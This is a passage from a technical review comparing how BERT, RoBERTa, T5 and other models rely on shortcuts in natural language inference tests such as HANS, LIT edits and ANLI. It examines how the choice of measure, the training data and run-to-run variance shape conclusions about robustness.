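The paper doesn't say whether the transformed sets also include unchanged pairs. If they do, a model that does better on MNLI will also do better on that part of the test. The appendix gives separate results for each edit. Pooling the five single edits on matched MNLI gives accuracies of 47.2%, 47.7%, 47.5% and 48.7% for the four models, in the order of the table. The scores for the whole transformed set are more than 20 points higher, so it must contain many easier pairs.

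Suppose a share $w$ of the set is unchanged. If $A$ is a model's accuracy on ordinary pairs and $E$ its accuracy on edited ones, then

$$\text{transformed score} = wA + (1-w)E$$

With $w = 0.6$, the formula gives 69.5, 71.0, 71.8 and 73.5, all within 0.3 points of the published scores. It fits less well for the models trained on edits, where it is off by 0.5 to 1.7 points, so the real mixture is probably more complicated. By this estimate, unchanged pairs account for about 3.4 of the 4.3 points that RoBERTa-large gains over BERT-base.

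For SNLI, pooling the edits gives a score of about 60% for every model, 13 points above the published scores. Adding unchanged pairs would widen that gap, so the transformed SNLI set probably contains few of them and a larger share of label-changing edits than the appendix lists. The two columns of transformed scores therefore probably differ because the sets contain different mixes of pairs, and they are weak evidence of how SNLI and MNLI models differ.

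### Edits that keep the label and edits that change it

To make the comparison clearer, the next table pools the appendix results into two groups: edits that keep the label (it-clefts and passives) and edits that make it neutral ("may" and the two changes of tense).

| Model | MNLI, label kept | MNLI, label changed | SNLI, label kept | SNLI, label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.6 | 17.8 | 90.5 | 11.2 |
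| BERT-large | 84.9 | 17.8 | 90.9 | 12.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 86.2 | 16.3 | 91.9 | 10.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.3 | 18.4 | 92.1 | 8.3 |

More accurate models are also more consistent on edits that keep the label. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that robustness on a task tends to increase as models approach the top score on it, and these results are consistent with that. On matched MNLI, the share of it-cleft pairs on which the model was right both times or wrong both times rises from 88.7% for BERT-base to 91.0% for RoBERTa-large. On SNLI, where all four models are more accurate, the share is between 95.7% and 97.4%. But a model can score well on this measure by ignoring the edit.

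On the edits that change the label, neither model size nor more pretraining text makes a clear difference to accuracy. On SNLI, the best model, RoBERTa-large, has the lowest score. Accuracy on the 905 SNLI pairs with "may" falls steadily from 8.6% for BERT-base to 5.4% for RoBERTa-large, so RoBERTa-large gets at least 29 pairs wrong that BERT-base gets right.

Luck explains most of that fall. All these pairs were originally entailments or contradictions. If a model wrongly calls the original neutral and repeats its answer after the edit, it will be right about the edited pair. Combining the accuracies with the consistency scores, as for contrast consistency, shows that BERT-base got both versions right for 2.8% of the "may" pairs and RoBERTa-large for 2.0%. Most of their correct answers therefore came from pairs whose original version they had got wrong, and a more accurate model has fewer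 such errors to benefit from. On matched MNLI, the share with both versions right rises from 6.3% to 8.1%, a very small improvement.

After training on LIT's edits, all four models get about 99% of the single label-changing edits on matched MNLI right, so the smaller models can learn these edits as well as the larger ones. Their scores differ only on the combined edits. When the premise is in the future tense, the hypothesis is in the past tense and both are it-clefts, BERT-base scores 46.7%, BERT-large 59.5%, RoBERTa-base 83.0% and RoBERTa-large 76.1%. This suggests that RoBERTa's additional pretraining text helps more than size. But on SNLI, BERT-large leads with 89.0% and RoBERTa-base scores 57.1%. The SNLI test has only 91 such pairs, and each model was trained only once, so neither ranking is reliable.

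### Three measures of one improvement

The answer still depends on the measure, even when the models and test pairs are the same. The table below uses the transformed MNLI set. The error ratio is the error rate on the special test divided by the error rate on ordinary pairs.

| Model | Accuracy on transformed set | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| BERT-large | 71.3 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
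| RoBERTa-base | 72.0 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.8 | 16.2 | 2.6 |

RoBERTa-large makes 36% fewer errors than BERT-base on ordinary pairs and 14% fewer on the transformed set. Its accuracy on the transformed set is 4.3 points higher, which supports the claim that scale helps. But the accuracy gap between the two sets is 1.4 points wider, which suggests that scale doesn't help, and the ratio of their error rates is about a third higher, which makes the problem look considerably worse. These results are compatible because the larger model improved on both sets, but much more on ordinary pairs.

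Accuracy alone rewards a model for general progress, as the unchanged pairs in this set illustrate. The gap has the opposite problem when the edited score hardly moves. With the mixture above,

$$\text{gap} = (1-w)(A-E)$$

so if $E$ stays the same, every point gained on ordinary pairs adds 0.4 points to the gap. The error ratio is sensitive to wrong labels. If every model fails the same mislabelled pairs in the special test, the error rate there can't fall below a certain level, and the ratio rises as ordinary errors become rarer.

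Effective robustness, a measure from research on image classifiers, compares a model with others of the same in-domain accuracy. Researchers first estimate, from a group of ordinary models, what score $\beta(A)$ on the special test usually goes with an in-domain accuracy of $A$. A model that scores $T$ then has

$$\text{effective robustness} = T - \beta(A)$$

A positive value means that the model does better on the special test than its general ability predicts. The claim that scale removes shortcuts requires something close to this. If the special test only tracked general progress, we would expect a value of zero.

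As a rough example, a straight line through the two BERT models rises by 0.81 points on the transformed set for each point on MNLI, and predicts 74.1% for RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large actually scores 73.8%, so its effective robustness is −0.3 points, or practically zero.

Two models make a poor baseline, though. On the revised SNLI pairs that Wen and colleagues used, the same method gives RoBERTa-large an effective robustness of −5.8, even though it has the smallest gap of the four models. The two BERT models differ by only 1.4 points on SNLI, so extending a line through them magnifies any noise in their scores. A reliable estimate needs many models with a wide range of in-domain accuracy.

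### BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on five tests

Several research teams have tested the same pretrained networks, so two of them, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, can be compared across tests. Each cell in the table below gives the BERT-base figure first, then the RoBERTa-large figure. The results on HANS come from Tu and colleagues, and those on the revised pairs come from Wen and colleagues. For the hard subset, the BERT-base results come from Liu and colleagues and the RoBERTa-large results from Nie and colleagues. The last two rows use matched MNLI pairs edited with LIT.

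| Test | In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on test | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 84.5, 89.1 | 62.5, 77.1 | 22.0, 12.0 | 2.4, 2.1 |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 84.8, 89.4 | 61.3, 73.6 | 23.6, 15.9 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| SNLI hard subset | 90.5, 92.7 | 80.3, 84.5 | 10.2, 8.2 | 2.1, 2.1 |
| LIT, label kept | 84.3, 90.0 | 83.6, 86.3 | 0.7, 3.7 | 1.0, 1.4 |
| LIT, label changed | 84.3, 90.0 | 17.8, 18.4 | 66.5, 71.6 | 5.2, 8.2 |

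Measured by the gap, RoBERTa-large relies less on shortcuts than BERT-base on HANS and the revised pairs, slightly less on the hard subset, and more on both kinds of LIT edit. Its error ratio is lower than BERT-base's only on HANS, about the same on the revised pairs and the hard subset, and higher on LIT. A researcher who reports the gap on HANS can therefore conclude that scale removes shortcuts, while one who tests the same two models on LIT can conclude that shortcuts persist.

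The fourth row needs careful reading because the pairs that LIT can edit are easier than average. On the original versions of those pairs, BERT-base scores 88.5% and RoBERTa-large 92.5%. The edits lower their scores by 4.9 and 6.2 points, respectively. This 1.3-point difference is much smaller than the rise in the gap from 0.7 to 3.7 suggests, and it may be noise, since the test has only about 1,200 pairs and the results come from one training run.

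The models also differ in both size and pretraining data. Each team fine-tuned its own models, on anything from 20,000 SNLI pairs to a full dataset or more, so the direction of change within each row is more trustworthy than any comparison of numbers between rows.

### Nineteen models with up to 13 billion parameters

A single team can avoid most of these differences by training every model itself, as Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues did in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*. They searched 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 for the combinations of training and test data that researchers use to study robustness, and kept 101 of them. They then fine-tuned 19 models from five families: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, T5 and GPT-2, an older family of next-word models from OpenAI. The models range from 60 million to 13 billion parameters.

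For each model, the study tried six learning rates for 1,000 steps and kept the one with the lowest training loss. It trained each model three times with different random seeds, unless the model was too big for a single GPU. The total of 51 trained models per task implies that three of the 19 models were trained only once, so the study doesn't show how much scores vary between runs for the largest models.

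The main results cover models with at least 85% in-domain accuracy and give the best score on each test, along with the gap for the model that achieved it. A negative gap means the model did better on the special test than on ordinary pairs. The last column comes from a more detailed appendix table, which doesn't cover every test.

| Test | Best score | Gap | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI hard subset, matched | 88.4 | 3.0 | T5-11B, trained on MNLI |
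| SNLI hard subset | 85.5 | 6.6 | Not named |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 82.9 | 9.2 | Not named |
| Single-word replacements | 97.9 | −6.7 | Not named |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | −6.8 | T5-11B, trained on SNLI |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 21.1 | DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on SNLI |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 21.9 | T5-3B, trained on SNLI |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0 | 26.1 | Not named |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5 | 38.6 | Not named |
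| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 42.5 | Not named |

The rows describe different models, so the column of best scores doesn't show how any single model performs. Where a row doesn't name the model, adding the score and the gap gives the model's in-domain accuracy. The sum is 92.1% for each of the SNLI hard subset, the revised pairs and ANLI, which is consistent with T5-3B and T5-11B trained on SNLI.

The published table also has a row for HANS as a whole, with a score of 98.9% and a gap of −6.8. These are the figures for lexical overlap, apparently copied by mistake. The three parts are the same size, so even a model that matched the best score on each part would average only 80.1%. The text also lists HANS among the tests that are still challenging.

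That ceiling of 80.1% is lower than the 82.1% that Bhargava and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters of T5-11B. Training data and fine-tuning can therefore affect HANS results as much as a large difference in size.

### How the best scores compare with earlier ones

The best models are nearly perfect on the lexical overlap part of HANS but often fail on the other two parts. If the best model on the subsequence part gets every entailed pair right, it gets only about 41% of the non-entailed pairs right and answers "entailment" for the rest. A model doesn't have to be very large to do well on lexical overlap. DeBERTa-v3-base, with 184 million parameters, scores 98.5% on that part after training on MNLI.

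The revised SNLI pairs give the best evidence in this study that better models rely less on shortcuts. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT-base on all of SNLI, it scored 90.4% on ordinary pairs and an average of 64.3% on the two kinds of revision. The best of the 19 models scores 92.1% on ordinary pairs and 82.9% on revised ones, which is 18% fewer errors than BERT-base on the ordinary pairs and 52% fewer on the revised ones. Its effective robustness relative to BERT-base would be strongly positive on almost any plausible baseline.

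The two teams may not have tested exactly the same pairs. If Gupta and colleagues included the 400 originals, the score on the revisions alone would be about 80.6%, and errors would still have fallen by 46%. Because the reported score is pooled, we also can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from using hypothesis cues less.

Progress on the SNLI hard subset is smaller. The best model scores 85.5%, one point above RoBERTa-large in the results from Nie and colleagues, though its overall SNLI accuracy is 0.6 points lower. About 61% of its errors fall in the hard subset, compared with 70% for RoBERTa-large. Under the rough model of cue use applied earlier to this subset, both language models fail to work out about 17% of the pairs, but the share of those on which they follow the cue drops from 71% for RoBERTa-large to 59%, as we would expect if scale weakened the shortcut. However,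 this drop rests on a difference of about one point in each score, and BERT-large had already reached 61% by the same count.

On MNLI, about 62% of T5-11B's errors fall in the matched hard subset, compared with 70% for BERT-base. At least part of that difference comes from the test, because only the BERT-base score is for the hidden version of the subset.

Round 1 of ANLI gives the fairest comparison with RoBERTa because it is the only round that the workers didn't write against RoBERTa. The best score in that round is 66.0%, 18 points above the 47.6% scored by RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI. In the later rounds, the gain is 27 or 28 points. An 18-point gain is still large for models with about the same SNLI accuracy, but many ANLI pairs require outside knowledge, so the gain may come more from the larger models' knowledge than from avoiding shortcuts.

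### Size, family and the choice of the best model

Many of the best scores belong to T5 models, and T5 differs from the other families in more than size. Its pretraining included a mixture of supervised tasks as well as raw text. The appendix gives SNLI accuracies that help to separate size from family:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 | 88.4 |
| T5-base | 222 | 90.1 |
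| T5-large | 737 | 91.2 |
| T5-3B | 2,800 | 92.2 |
| T5-11B | 11,300 | 92.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 91.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435 | 92.2 |
| OPT-13B | 12,800 | 91.4 |

Within T5, accuracy rises with size up to 3 billion parameters and then levels off. Across model families, size says little about accuracy. RoBERTa-large does slightly better than OPT-13B with one thirty-sixth of the parameters, and DeBERTa-v3-large matches the two largest T5 models.

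The appendix also names the model with the smallest gap on each test. There are 45 tests or parts of tests for models trained on SNLI, most of them categories in NLI Diagnostics. T5-3B has the smallest gap on 11 of them, DeBERTa-v3-large on 10, T5-11B on 8 and OPT-13B on 4. Nine other models share the remaining 12. The three leading models have almost the same SNLI accuracy, so the gap ranks them in nearly the same order as accuracy on the test would. Among models that are equally good on SNLI, having 26 times as many parameters evidently gave T5-11B no general advantage over DeBERTa-v3-large. (The count is only a rough guide, because some categories overlap and many have few pairs.)

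When models differ in accuracy, the one with the smallest gap between its MNLI and HANS scores may not be the most accurate on HANS. OPT-125M has the smallest gap of all the MNLI-trained models on the subsequence part of HANS, at 18.3 points, but it scores 56.1% there, barely above chance. Its gap is small because it scores only 74.4% on MNLI. T5-3B has a larger gap, at 21.9 points, but scores 14 points higher on the subsequence part.

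### Changing the training data instead of the size

Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, a dataset that crowd workers and a language model created together, to see how models trained on higher-quality data would do. The model's in-domain accuracy is 78.3%, too low for their main comparison. The table shows this model's results beside the best results for models trained on the older datasets.

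| Test | Best earlier score | WANLI-trained score | Best earlier model's gap | WANLI-trained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI hard subset, matched | 88.4 | 79.3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| SNLI hard subset | 85.5 | 74.1 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Revised SNLI pairs | 82.9 | 76.2 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 99.0 | −6.8 | −20.7 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 79.1 | 21.1 | −0.8 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 97.8 | 21.9 | −19.5 |
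| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 42.5 | 25.6 |

The gap shrinks in every row, and the paper concludes that the model is more robust on several tests, including HANS, the revised pairs and the SNLI hard subset. The accuracies support this for HANS. The score on its subsequence part rises by 27.5 points, more than any increase in model size produced in this study. Unless WANLI contains many sentences with the same structure, this is strong evidence that better training data can weaken the overlap shortcut.

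The WANLI model is 7 to 11 points less accurate than the best earlier models on the two hard subsets and the revised pairs. Its gaps are smaller only because its in-domain accuracy is much lower. The gaps also measure different things. For a model trained on SNLI, the gap on the hard subset compares hard SNLI pairs with all SNLI pairs, while for the WANLI model it compares them with WANLI pairs, which may be more difficult for unrelated reasons. A score on the easy SNLI subset would show whether the WANLI model still does better when the hypothesis cue points to the right label, but the paper doesn't report one.

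(The WANLI model's score on the single-word replacements is 78.3%, exactly its in-domain accuracy. That may be a coincidence or another copying error, so it's safer not to rely on it.)

### The same shortcuts in a neighbouring task

Word overlap still causes the models in this study to make many errors in paraphrase detection, although it causes hardly any on one part of HANS. The best of the models trained on ordinary question pairs scores 50.9% on PAWS, with a gap of 42 points. That is some progress from the 39.5% that RoBERTa-large scored in the experiments by Tu and colleagues.

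A set of 53 small tests for the same task shows this even more directly. The tests follow CheckList, a method that checks one basic skill at a time with simple examples. In one test, models must decide whether "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" and "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" are duplicates. No model scores above 60% on it, although the lexical-overlap part of HANS contains the same swap of subject and object. So a pretrained network may show a skill after NLI training but lack it after training on another task.

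This is one of seven tests on which no model scores above 60%. In two of the other six, the printed label contradicts the description of the test, so wrong labels may explain some of the failures.

Larger models do better on these tests overall, but accuracy does not rise steadily with size. T5-11B scores below 60% on 15% of the tests, compared with 28% for RoBERTa-large and 36% for the largest GPT-2. Moving up one size within a family lowered accuracy by ten points or more at least once on 38% of the tests for OPT and 23% for T5, but on only 2% for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Part of this difference arises because RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only two sizes each in this study, so accuracy could drop at only one step. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, and found no improvement over T5-11B.

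### Automatic attacks on the 19 models

The choice of measure has an even larger effect when a program searches for an edit that makes the model fail. The usual success rate is the share of correctly labelled pairs for which the program finds an edit that changes the model's answer. One such attack, which replaces words, has a success rate of 94.9% on the largest GPT-2, fine-tuned on MNLI. The rate fell to 6% when Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged the correct label to be unchanged and a separate classifier did not detect that the text had been edited.

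The lower figure is partly a correction, because the usual measure counts a changed answer as a failure even when the new answer is right. For three of the five attacks studied, an average of about 40% of the edits changed the correct label. But part of the fall comes from the separate classifier, which had been trained on edits from this same attack. The 6% therefore measures GPT-2 with that classifier as a filter in front of it, and is weak evidence of whether GPT-2 itself had learned to ignore misleading words.

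### Contrast sets in other tasks

For contrast sets, training all 19 models on ten datasets with three seeds would have required 570 training runs. Gupta and colleagues instead used one model, Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 that Google trained to follow instructions. They prompted it with an instruction and eight worked examples for each dataset. Its training had already included data for every task but one, so its results are closer to those of a fine-tuned model than you would expect from a prompted model.

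On every dataset, Flan-T5 scores much higher on the original items than on contrast consistency. Part of that difference comes from how consistency is calculated, so the comparison with the older models that Gardner and colleagues tested is more informative. Flan-T5's consistency is much higher than theirs on four datasets, including film reviews and a test about how long or how often events happen. On two reading tests, BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5 beat the older models on the original items without a similar improvement in consistency.

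Asking the model to reason step by step did not raise consistency on any dataset. Tülu 2, which has 13 billion parameters and newer pretraining, was less consistent than Flan-T5 on every dataset except PERSPECTRUM, the one about supporting and opposing statements.

The task also makes a large difference. Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise both film reviews and NLI pairs. The best fine-tuned model for reviews scores 94.5% on the revised versions, with a gap of 2.1 points, compared with 82.9% and a gap of 9.2 points for the revised SNLI pairs. Judging whether a review is positive or negative involves only one text and two labels. The words workers change to reverse a review often express the opinion directly, while in NLI the effect of a changed word depends on the other sentence.

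## Why the verdicts differ

RoBERTa-large does much better than BERT-base on HANS but hardly any better on LIT's label-changing edits. These results can both be accurate because wrong answers also have causes other than shortcuts, and the mix of those causes differs between kinds of test.

### Causes of wrong and right answers

Take an invented pair with the premise "No dogs are running" and the hypothesis "No puppies are running". The correct label is entailment, because puppies are dogs. A model can lose this point in four ways:

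- It follows a cue: "no" in the hypothesis suggests contradiction, so it answers "contradiction".
- It lacks a skill: it can't work out that "no" reverses the relation between dogs and puppies, so it answers "neutral".
- It never saw the construction in training: it could have learned the reversal, but no training pair required it, so it also answers "neutral".
- The label is wrong: it answers "entailment", but the dataset has the pair down as neutral.

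A right answer is just as ambiguous. The model may have worked out the relation, or it may have trained on many pairs with the same pattern. It would also answer "entailment" if it relied on word overlap, since three of the four words match.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence because it leaves out which label the model chose, and that label helps to identify a cue. The label can't distinguish a missing skill from an unseen construction, because both produce "neutral" here. Further training can distinguish them. If a few suitable examples fix the problem, the model was able to learn the construction but had lacked examples of it.

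The design of a test can rule out some causes of error in advance. HANS generates its pairs from templates, so few of its labels are wrong. A hard subset contains ordinary test pairs, so unfamiliar constructions explain few of the errors. When the premise is revised and the hypothesis stays the same, a model can't do well by reading the hypothesis alone. But other experiments are needed to distinguish errors caused by relying on a cue from errors caused by a missing skill, because none of these designs can do so.

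### Whether models use the cues

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies how models judge the failures of AI agents, repeats the warning that when a classifier succeeds without seeing the premise, this doesn't prove that models given the full input use the same cues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether they do with RoBERTa-base, which scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences.

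Two researchers chose test pairs that either a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They then rewrote the premise without changing the hypothesis. In one pair, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. The new premise puts the girl on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

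The table gives RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the edited pairs, with 50 pairs for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

RoBERTa-base's average accuracy is 73%. A model that always followed the hypothesis cues would score close to zero, and a bag-of-words classifier that saw both sentences scored 16%. RoBERTa-base therefore overrides the cues most of the time, even on pairs chosen because the cues were strong. The "but they don't" in the paper's title is still an overstatement, since the model gets more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

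Srikanth and Rudinger also write that accuracy is consistently above 70%, but it is 42% when a neutral pair becomes an entailment. With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 7 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. RoBERTa gets 90% right when a contradiction becomes an entailment, so it isn't generally reluctant to answer "entailment". It may be following cues for neutral, or some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers, since a revised premise rarely makes an added motive certain.

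BERT-base did worse on the revised premises from Kaushik and colleagues, at 54.3%, although nobody had selected those pairs for strong cues. Part of the difference must come from the model, but the edits also differ. Kaushik's workers changed as little as possible, while Srikanth and Rudinger often rewrote half the sentence, which gives the model more evidence for the new label. A model can therefore appear to use or ignore the premise depending on how much of it the editor changed.

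A test that takes less work replaces the premise with one from a random pair. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) use it in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. For every pair that the model labels entailment or contradiction, they swap in five random premises and count how often the answer changes. The correct answer after a swap is almost always neutral, and the researchers found no exceptions when they checked 50 swapped pairs in each of three NLI datasets. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they conclude that reliance on partial input depends mainly on the data, which is a more cautious conclusion than the one Srikanth and Rudinger drew from RoBERTa-base.

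Aspillaga and colleagues deleted premises, which produced an unfamiliar format that undermined their test. Elazar and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping premises instead, but their test is easy to pass. A model only has to detect that a sentence about the National Gallery is unrelated to one about villages in need of repair, and low word overlap is enough for that. A high score therefore shows that the model uses the premise, but not that it draws inferences from it.

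### Cues that a premise-blind classifier misses

Dataset builders often treat a near-chance score on the premise-blind check as a sign that their data are clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets to show why this is unsafe. For the simpler one, they copied each SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat one-third accuracy on this dataset, but a model that sees the premise can score 100% without any inference.

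A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so the other dataset hides the label in both sentences. Each premise starts with one of three code words (A, C or E) and each hypothesis with one of three others (B, D or F):

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
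| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and column of the table, so the two code words together determine the label, but either one alone gives no information about it. Word overlap is a naturally occurring cue of the same kind, since it also depends on both sentences.

To find out whether SNLI contains other cues like this, Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, about a quarter of the gain from adding the full premise, which raised it to 88.3%. A person given only the noun "camera" wouldn't conclude that the premise contradicts "The young boy is crying", but the noun helped the classifier choose that label, probably because children in SNLI's photos tend to smile at cameras.

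The paper describes this as solving 15% of the hard examples, which is the 4.5-point gain divided by the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. This is a net figure, so the classifier may also have lost some pairs it used to get right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* reports gains and losses separately for this reason. A correct answer on a hard pair can come from a cue the filter couldn't detect, but this effect is far too small to explain the results of models that get 80% of the hard pairs right.

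### What a little extra training reveals

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith aim to separate a model's weaknesses from those of its training data. After the brief further training on stress-test pairs described earlier, they compare accuracy on ordinary and stress-test pairs and distinguish three outcomes.

If the gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds, they blame the original training data for lacking such examples. This happened on the stress tests for word overlap and negation. With 100 extra pairs, less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap on both tests. That is good evidence that ESIM didn't lack the skill, but it doesn't show whether ESIM had been following a cue or had never seen the phrase the test adds. ESIM may also have learned to ignore only that phrase, as the BiLSTM that failed on "green is not red" did.

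If neither score changes, they attribute the failure to the model. The spelling-error test gave this result, even for a version of ESIM that read words letter by letter. The length-mismatch test did too, but ESIM started with a gap of only 2.5 points there, so there was little to close. Wrong labels could also leave both scores unchanged, because no model can learn errors that follow no pattern.

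If ordinary accuracy falls, the two kinds of data conflict in some way. On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 pairs and DAM with 750, but both got worse at MNLI. Neither is likely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three simple rules score over 80% on this test. One of them uses the phrases "more than" and "less than", which appear in 35% of the pairs, nearly always with the neutral label. (The paper places the phrases in the hypothesis, but under the rules that Naik and colleagues used to generate the test, they appear in the premises of neutral pairs.)

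The method fails when every example in a test has the same correct label, as in the antonymy test, because the model quickly learns to give that label every time. LIT's label-changing edits have the same defect.

The outcome also depends on the model. Training on MoNLI's negated pairs led to the first outcome for BERT-base and the third for ESIM, perhaps because pretraining allowed BERT to learn the reversal without losing what it had already learned. Pretraining doesn't always have that effect. When *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) used 100 to 300 extra examples to inoculate RoBERTa-large on a form of NLI with tables as premises, accuracy rose on the altered pairs and fell on the original ones.

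### How much a size effect must exceed

Random variation between training runs is another source of disagreement. Two runs of the same model on the same data start from different random values in the output layer and process the pairs in a different order. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained each of eight models ten times on SNLI and MNLI together and reported the mean and standard deviation on 15 datasets.

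Suppose a researcher trains a base model and a large model once each, and their scores vary between runs with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. If size made no difference, the two scores would still differ by more than

$$1.96\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

about one time in twenty. A size effect should exceed this threshold before anyone relies on it. The table compares the average gain from base to large over ten runs with the threshold for a single pair of runs, both in percentage points.

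| Test | BERT, gain | BERT, threshold | RoBERTa, gain | RoBERTa, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| SNLI hard subset | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| HANS | 10.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Length mismatch | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Word overlap | 4.9 | 3.8 | −0.3 | 3.9 |
| Negation phrase | 6.9 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Antonymy | 7.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Numerical reasoning | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 12.2 |

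On MNLI, a gain of half a point is enough to count as real. On numerical reasoning, even a gain of ten points could be luck. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, RoBERTa-large would score below RoBERTa-base in about one comparison out of eleven. With ten runs of each model, the required gains fall to about a third of their size. All the gains in the table then count as real except RoBERTa's on word overlap, where the larger model is no better.

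These averages are also better evidence about scale than most single runs. BERT-large makes 12% fewer errors than BERT-base on MNLI and 27% fewer on HANS, as we would expect if size weakened the overlap shortcut. RoBERTa-large makes 19% fewer errors than RoBERTa-base on MNLI but only 13% fewer on HANS, where RoBERTa had already gained a lot from its larger pretraining text.

They also help with BERT-large, which had looked like an exception on the hard subset. Zhou and colleagues give it 82.3% there, the same as Nie and colleagues did, but 92.1% on SNLI as a whole instead of 90.4%. The exception came from an unusually low overall score. In Zhou's results, BERT-large makes 10% fewer errors than BERT-base on SNLI and 5% fewer on the hard pairs, and for RoBERTa the figures are 14% and 11%. Size alone doesn't remove errors on hard pairs any faster than other errors. (The overall and hard scores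 seem to come from different parts of SNLI, so the comparison is rough.)

Template tests vary most because their pairs resemble one another. Let $C_i$ be 1 if a run gets pair $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. For $N$ pairs, the variance of accuracy between runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

The first term comes from individual pairs and shrinks as a test grows. The second comes from pairs that a run tends to get right or wrong together, and adding more pairs from the same template doesn't reduce it. For BERT-base on HANS, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.51. By this measure, HANS's 30,000 pairs are only as informative as about 130 independent ones.

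Similar average scores can hide much larger differences on specific types of example. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* describes 100 runs of BERT-base that all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On HANS, their accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, and on the subset that swaps subject and object it ranged from 0% to 66%. The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a 50-point difference on them changes the total by only about 8 points. One run could support the claim that BERT relies on overlap and another the claim that it has partly stopped, even though model size and training data were the same.

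The runs may have reached two different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs that do well on lexical overlap and the runs that fail lie in separate "basins", regions of parameter values with low training loss and higher loss between them. If so, ordinary training can lead the same network either to use grammar or to treat the sentence more like a bag of words, and MNLI accuracy can't distinguish the two.

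Repeated runs also help find errors that have little to do with luck. All 100 runs got the same 526 of MNLI's 9,815 development pairs wrong, about a third of the errors in a typical run. Some of those pairs have doubtful labels. One hypothesis labeled as entailed ends with "said the report", although the premise mentions no report. Other pairs require counting or world knowledge, and some have high overlap without being entailments, which is consistent with models using the shortcut. A researcher could relabel a set this small by hand before deciding which explanation is most common.

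Results also depend on when training stops. Zhou and colleagues usually chose the checkpoint, a saved state of the model, that did best on MNLI. When they instead chose it using part of each special test, BERT-base's average rose from 59.9% to 66.0% on word overlap and from 41.1% to 48.2% on numerical reasoning. The word-overlap gain is larger than the gain from BERT-base to BERT-large.

### The dispute over old models

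When results depend this much on the model and the run, failures need careful description, and Bowman argues that they often don't get it. His main example is a 2017 test that adds a distracting sentence to reading passages. The best system in the original experiment scored 39 on F1, which measures how well an answer matches the correct words. BERT-base later scored 64 and XLNet-base scored 69, with about half the original error. Papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning.

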